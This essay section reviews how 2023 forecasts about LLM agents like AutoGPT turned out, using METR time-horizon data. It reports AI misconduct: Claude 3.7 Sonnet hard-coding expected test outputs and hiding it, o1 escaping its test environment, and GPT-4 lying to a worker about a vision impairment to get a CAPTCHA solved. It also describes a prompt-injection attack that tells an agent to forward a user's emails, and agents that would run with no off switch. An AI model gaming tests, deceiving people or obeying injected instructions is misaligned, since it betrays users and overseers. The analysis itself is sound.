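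Recent defenders of the thesis have moved their argument from wrapping to training. The companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book says that AI companies grow their systems rather than craft them, and that "as AIs are trained to be more effective, they tend to get more driven". On this view, a company can turn a tool into an agent without deciding to. Training a model to solve harder problems also makes it more persistent, because persistence helps it solve them.

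The site's examples are models that did things nobody had asked for. OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to make a program pass tests, it sometimes wrote code that simply returned the expected answers, and users reported that it hid this from them. Anthropic clearly didn't want that, but cheating that goes unnoticed earns the same reward in training as honest work. The example is good evidence that training shapes what a model pursues, regardless of its instructions. This was the worry about Herd's hope that a goal in plain English would keep agents safe.

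It is weaker evidence that drive appears without anyone seeking it. Anthropic was training Claude for long programming jobs because it wanted an agent, so the model's persistence may be what the company intended, with the cheating as a by-product. The site also cites GPT-4, which in a 2023 test told a human worker that it had a vision impairment so that he would solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) for it. GPT-4 was a chat model with little training in long tasks. If the story shows initiative, that initiative came before the training that supposedly produces it, and by Addison's account the testers of that time had to coax the model along.

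A cleaner test would be to train a model heavily on problems that need no actions, such as mathematics, then run it in a plain loop on tasks it had never practised. If it persisted and recovered from errors much better than a model without that training, the site's claim would hold even for developers who only wanted a clever adviser. Otherwise, agency would come from training on agents' work, which a company chooses to do.

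## How the forecasts of 2023 turned out

Several of the people who argued about AutoGPT and BabyAGI also made written forecasts, some with dates. The table shows how accurate the forecasts were, for those that can be at least partly checked.

| Who | When | Forecast | How it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| thezvi | April 2023 | Agents overhyped at first, with no run of major successes or incidents | Right |
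| thezvi | April 2023 | The best agents do bounded tasks and often ask for help | Right for 2023 and 2024, partly out of date since |
| thezvi | April 2023 | Important economic effects at about the GPT-4.5 level, or in about a year if that takes long | Wrong about the year, roughly right about the level |
| thezvi | April 2023 | Prompt injection a major problem | Right, though nobody can check the odds he gave |
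| thezvi | April 2023 | Agents loose on the internet with no off switch by the end of 2023 | Wrong |
| thezvi | April 2023 | A popular online world of AI characters within a year, many in 2024 | Wrong |
| thezvi | April 2023 | GPT-5 agents much more robust | Right |
| Herd | April 2023 | An internet full of AI bots within a year | Wrong |
| Kokotajlo | April 2023 | Will have been very wrong if AI is still "basically autocomplete" in five years | Not due until April 2028, but nearly settled in his favour |
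| Constantin | April 2023 | No dangerous, truly goal-driven AI in the 2020s | Open, though she has withdrawn much of the argument |
| A LessWrong commenter | 2023 | Agency will come mostly from the wrapper | Wrong so far |
| The same commenter | 2023 | AI novels match bookstore novels by 1 December 2025 (70 per cent) | Past its date, but needs a blind trial to grade |

### thezvi's list

thezvi made the most forecasts, and he predicted that they would look silly, probably by the end of May. The first one held up. He expected programs like AutoGPT to stay severely limited in the short term, and the tests of 2023 bear him out. He was less accurate about the pace of repair, since he also wrote that the programs of April were much worse than those that would exist two weeks later. METR found that an AutoGPT release from August 2023 did noticeably worse than a basic wrapper around the same model.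 Four months of work by a large crowd had not caught up with a plain loop.

He expected sudden jumps because of how AutoGPT works. It divides a job into subtasks until each is small enough to do directly. Once it could reliably finish subtasks of a certain size, he thought, a user could treat each as one step, batch several together, and repeat the process at the next level up. But batching also makes failure more likely. If a subtask fails one time in ten, five in a row succeed 59 per cent of the time, and five such batches in a row succeed only 7 per cent of the time. If it fails one time in a hundred, the figures are 95 and 78 per cent. The method works only if the small steps are very reliable, and the programs of 2023 were far less reliable than that.

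His forecast about bounded tasks followed from these limits. He thought the successful agents would be "less universal, less auto", mostly use tricks their makers knew to work, and often stop to ask a person. Agentless, a 2024 program that led a model through three fixed stages of software repair, fits this description closely. Coding agents have since moved away from fixed methods and choose their own steps for hours at a time, but their tasks have stayed more bounded because they still do best on jobs whose results a program can check.

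thezvi expected agents to have important economic effects roughly when they had good access to a model at the level of GPT-4.5, or in something like a year if that took a long time. OpenAI did not release GPT-4.5 until February 2025, so the one-year forecast applied, and it was wrong. In spring 2024 the best agents were still solving about one in eight of SWE-bench's software problems. The forecast tied to GPT-4.5 did better. In the same month as GPT-4.5, Anthropic released an early version of Claude Code and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first model in METR's table with a time horizon of an hour. The timing was partly luck, because a forecast stated in GPT numbers assumes that models improve in one way, and by 2025 they were improving in at least two. GPT-4.5 was mainly a larger chat model, whereas Anthropic had trained its model to reason at length and to write software.

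Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that an agent will read. The agent planning the Glasgow trip might open a museum's website where somebody has added a line telling any AI to forward the user's emails to a stranger. The wrapper gives the model the user's goal and the page as one stretch of text, and the model may follow either. A chat user who pastes in the same page risks a strange answer, but an agent with access to email can do what the page asks. thezvi expected this to be a major problem, and when OpenAI and Anthropic released agents that browse the web in 2025, both companies warned users about it. He also wrote that anyone who ignored the danger had "a high probability of regretting it". Nobody can check that forecast without knowing how many users ignored the danger and how many of them came to harm.

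His clearest miss was the forecast that by the end of 2023 people would have "set loose" agents that nobody could control or shut down. Such an agent needs a downloadable model, which no company can switch off, and enough ability to keep itself running, for example by paying for a computer. No model met both conditions in 2023. GPT-4 ran on OpenAI's machines, and even it managed only the easiest of Kinniment and colleagues' survival tasks. Vicuna, which anyone could download, scored zero inside Auto-GPT. A hobbyist could have lost access to a script running on a rented computer, but the script would have stopped once the rent went unpaid. ChaosGPT had shown that someone was willing to set an agent loose, and he treated that willingness as nearly sufficient.

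He was too early about games as well. He expected popular online worlds full of AI characters within a year, many more of them in 2024, and a boom in virtual reality as a result. Hobbyists and startups did build small versions of the Stanford and Google town, but none became a hit in that time and virtual reality did not boom. Cost may be part of the reason. Take a game with 25 characters, each calling GPT-3.5 once a minute with 2,000 tokens of text. At the prices of April 2023 it costs

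25 × 60 × 2 × $0.002 = $6 an hour

to run for one player. After ten hours the model calls have cost about as much as a big new game sells for. A company could spread the cost over many players in one shared world, but a single-player game would have lost money on its keenest customers.

thezvi did better on the next generation of models. He expected agents to improve a great deal with it, and those built on GPT-5 to be "much more robust, and a lot scarier". GPT-5's time horizon in METR's table is 214 minutes, 61 times the first GPT-4's 3.5 minutes. He also predicted that testing models at the GPT-5 level would not be easy. In 2026 METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure the strongest models.

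### Herd's year, and his explanation of the delay

In *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, Seth Herd expected that within a year, by April 2024, the internet would be full of bots "thinking" things up and doing them. He didn't say how many bots would count as "full", but the forecast was wrong by any reasonable count. The agents of spring 2024 could not reliably finish an afternoon's work, and Herd later wrote that progress had been a bit slower than he expected.

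He wrote this in a comment under his own post, no earlier than December 2024, since he mentions a reasoning version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash that came out that month. He said there were two main reasons for the delay, but he listed three.

The first was that models turned out to be worse at reasoning step by step than he had assumed. People rely heavily on such reasoning but seldom write all of it down, so the text that models are trained on contains many conclusions and few of the steps that led to them. Companies had to train models specially, as OpenAI did with o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek with R1, before long reasoning worked well. Another LessWrong commenter expected agency to need special training too. Prompting had never convincingly produced long reasoning, and in the commenter's view it was then doing no better with agency.

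The second reason surprised Herd. Web pages are written in HTML, which language models ought to read well, but he had heard that the HTML on real pages is a mess, and developers spent their time building workarounds by hand. Length was probably a problem too. If a shop's page contains 100,000 characters of code, and a token is about four characters, the page takes up 25,000 tokens, about three times GPT-4's standard context window in 2023. A model has to find the price and the "buy" button somewhere in that code, while a person looking at the screen sees both at once. A model that can interpret a screenshot has the same advantage. Herd noted that Anthropic's computer-use feature and two Google DeepMind projects, Astra and Mariner, all relied on vision.

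His third reason was that developers had been more enthusiastic about improving models than about improving agents. This counts slightly against the strong version of the attempt claim, because the companies with the most money were slower to build agents than he had expected. But the focus on models probably didn't delay anything. It produced the reasoning and vision that he had listed as missing in his other two reasons, while more work on wrappers around GPT-4 had achieved little.

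In the same comment he made a new forecast that progress should accelerate because the large companies were turning to agents. This can be checked roughly against METR's table. The time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to 60 in the 23 months before February 2025, doubling every 5.6 months, and from 60 minutes to 320 in the next nine months, doubling every 3.7. The confidence intervals are wide, and METR has since corrected its figures a little, but the change is in the direction he predicted.

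He was less sure about the title of his post. He asked himself whether agents had changed the alignment landscape and answered, "I'm not sure." He still expected them to, because he thought they would probably be the first dangerous AIs with general ability, but few people were working on the safety of agents as distinct from the models inside them. He had also changed his mind about the main advantage of agents. In 2023 he thought it was that people could read an agent's thoughts in English. He now thought it was that developers train language models to follow instructions as intended, which might keep an agent correctable even when its goal is badly worded.

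### Kokotajlo's condition, clause by clause

In the forum thread that West began, Daniel Kokotajlo said he would count himself "very wrong and very surprised" if four things were all true five years later, in April 2028:

1. The most advanced systems are still basically autocomplete.
2. They cannot take a long series of actions, reacting to the result of each, with humans out of the loop.
3. They cannot learn online, meaning go on learning while in use.
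4. None of this is because people coordinated to slow down progress towards agents.

The second clause has already failed. AgencyBench's scenarios take 90 tool calls on average, and METR's agents work alone from start to finish on tasks that take skilled people hours. Companies will still be able to build such agents in 2028, so he is now very unlikely to lose.

The other clauses are less clear. The models still produce text one token at a time, as autocomplete does, but training on the results of whole jobs has made the comparison misleading. A sceptic could fairly dispute the clause about online learning. An agent such as Claude Code can react to a mistake it made ten minutes earlier, because the mistake is still in its context window, and it can keep notes in a file. But the underlying model does not change, and the next run starts from the same model. Whether reacting to mistakes and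 keeping notes count as learning depends on the definition, which Kokotajlo did not give.

The clause about coordination would matter only if agents had not arrived. They did arrive, so there is no need to decide whether any particular pause counts as coordination.

His condition was also much weaker than his claim. He had written that AI was heading towards "pretty much exactly" the agents that Yudkowsky's institute feared, which pursue their own goals competently against people's wishes. Widespread, diligent coding agents that do what their users want would meet his condition without being what the institute predicted. So he was right about the part he offered to be judged on, but he gave no date for the rest.

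### Constantin's decade

The phrase people remember from Sarah Constantin's essay, "not in the 2020s", is thezvi's summary. He quotes her as writing "likely not in the 2030s", and remarked that this expressed little confidence over a short period. Her forecast was about an AI that could threaten humanity's existence, with a causal model of the world and goals that survive a change in its concepts, so competent coding agents don't refute it.

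They weaken the half of her argument about causes. An agent that repairs software changes a line, runs the test and sees whether the fault is still there, so in that setting it can learn from the effects of its own actions. There is much less evidence about the other half, whether an agent can keep its goal when it has to rethink every part of that goal.

When Constantin revisited the essay in *Rethinking AI*, about a year after writing it, she said the industry would probably create minds as fully intelligent as ours "sooner-or-later", but she gave no new date. She still thought the models of the time lacked whatever would let an AI robustly protect itself and gather resources, a claim that could still be tested. OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test, but it did so to finish its assigned task, so it isn't an example of either. She also still thought that mastering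 the physical world takes contact with it. She offered to bet that no drug would enter clinical trials without some test-tube experiment before the animal tests, a prediction that is easier to settle than anything she wrote about agency.

### The wrapper forecast and the novel

The debate about whether long tasks require something like wanting produced the most careful forecast of the year. One LessWrong commenter predicted, with 70 per cent confidence, that by 1 December 2025 AI would write novels that won at least half of their comparisons with novels picked at random from a typical American bookstore. The judges would be people who didn't know which was which, or language models that mostly agreed with such people. If that happened, the commenter was 85 per cent confident that AIs "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it. Together, that makes

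0.70 × 0.85 = 0.595

or about 60 per cent that a mere tool could write a good long book by the end of 2025.

The first part is precise enough to grade, but only by running the trial. The second part isn't, because the two sides could not agree on what "tool-like" meant. A critic replied that this question was almost the whole disagreement and that a precise definition was many scientific insights away. The commenter proposed letting people judge, for example by polling AI researchers on how strongly a system seemed to want things.

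A third participant defined a system as tool-like if it has no unconditional preferences about the outside world and a random sample of its behaviour is very unlikely to include a powerful optimiser that resists correction. A calculator meets this definition, but a larger system that uses the calculator to pursue a goal may not, so the answer depends on what is counted as part of the system. By this definition, most models that have only learned to predict text are tools, while systems trained by reinforcement learning on distant rewards are not. If that is right, developers moved beyond tools when they began training models on long tasks, and the 85 per cent forecast was about a kind of model that the leading companies stopped relying on.

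The same commenter expected most real-world agency to come from the wrapper, which would prompt the model to plan, criticise, execute, review and repeat, rather than from the model itself. Later evidence points the other way. METR's Triframe resembles that design, yet GPT-5 did about as well in Codex's simple loop as it did in Triframe, and further training improved GPT-4 far more than METR's work on wrappers did. Wrappers can still add a good deal to the performance of some models that can already act.

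### Forecasts that nobody can grade

Some forecasts lacked a date, a threshold or both. thezvi expected growing pressure to give agents more authority and take them "off the leash", which, like Gwern's thesis, can be true no matter how slowly people give in to it. He expected Microsoft and Google to keep a human in the loop of their office products "for a good while". He also expected testers to find alarming abilities in some future model, and its developers to move the goalposts and release it anyway, but he didn't say who would judge where the goalposts had been. Herd thought that watching agents think would shift public opinion, without saying whose opinion or by how much.

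Small changes would have made most of these forecasts testable. For example, "In April 2025 Microsoft's office assistant will still need the user's approval before it sends an email" is roughly the same prediction about the human in the loop, and anyone with a subscription could have checked it.

### Timing and mechanism

Nearly all the forecasts that got the timing wrong were too early, and they came from thezvi and Herd. Both expected wrappers to improve quickly, though thezvi allowed years for the hardest part and expected better models to help. Their dates were too early largely because both were wrong about where the missing skills would come from.

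Forecasters who were wrong about the mechanism were not always wrong about the timing. The LessWrong commenter was wrong about wrappers but allowed until the end of 2025, by which time agents were finishing tasks of several hours. Constantin made a different mistake about the mechanism. She doubted that the industry would try hard enough, which pushed her forecast later. Kokotajlo named no mechanism and allowed five years, which was the safest way to be right. With so few forecasters, this is only a loose pattern. Only Herd made the same kind of forecast twice. By the second time, he expected the missing skills to come from the model, and the acceleration he predicted began within months.
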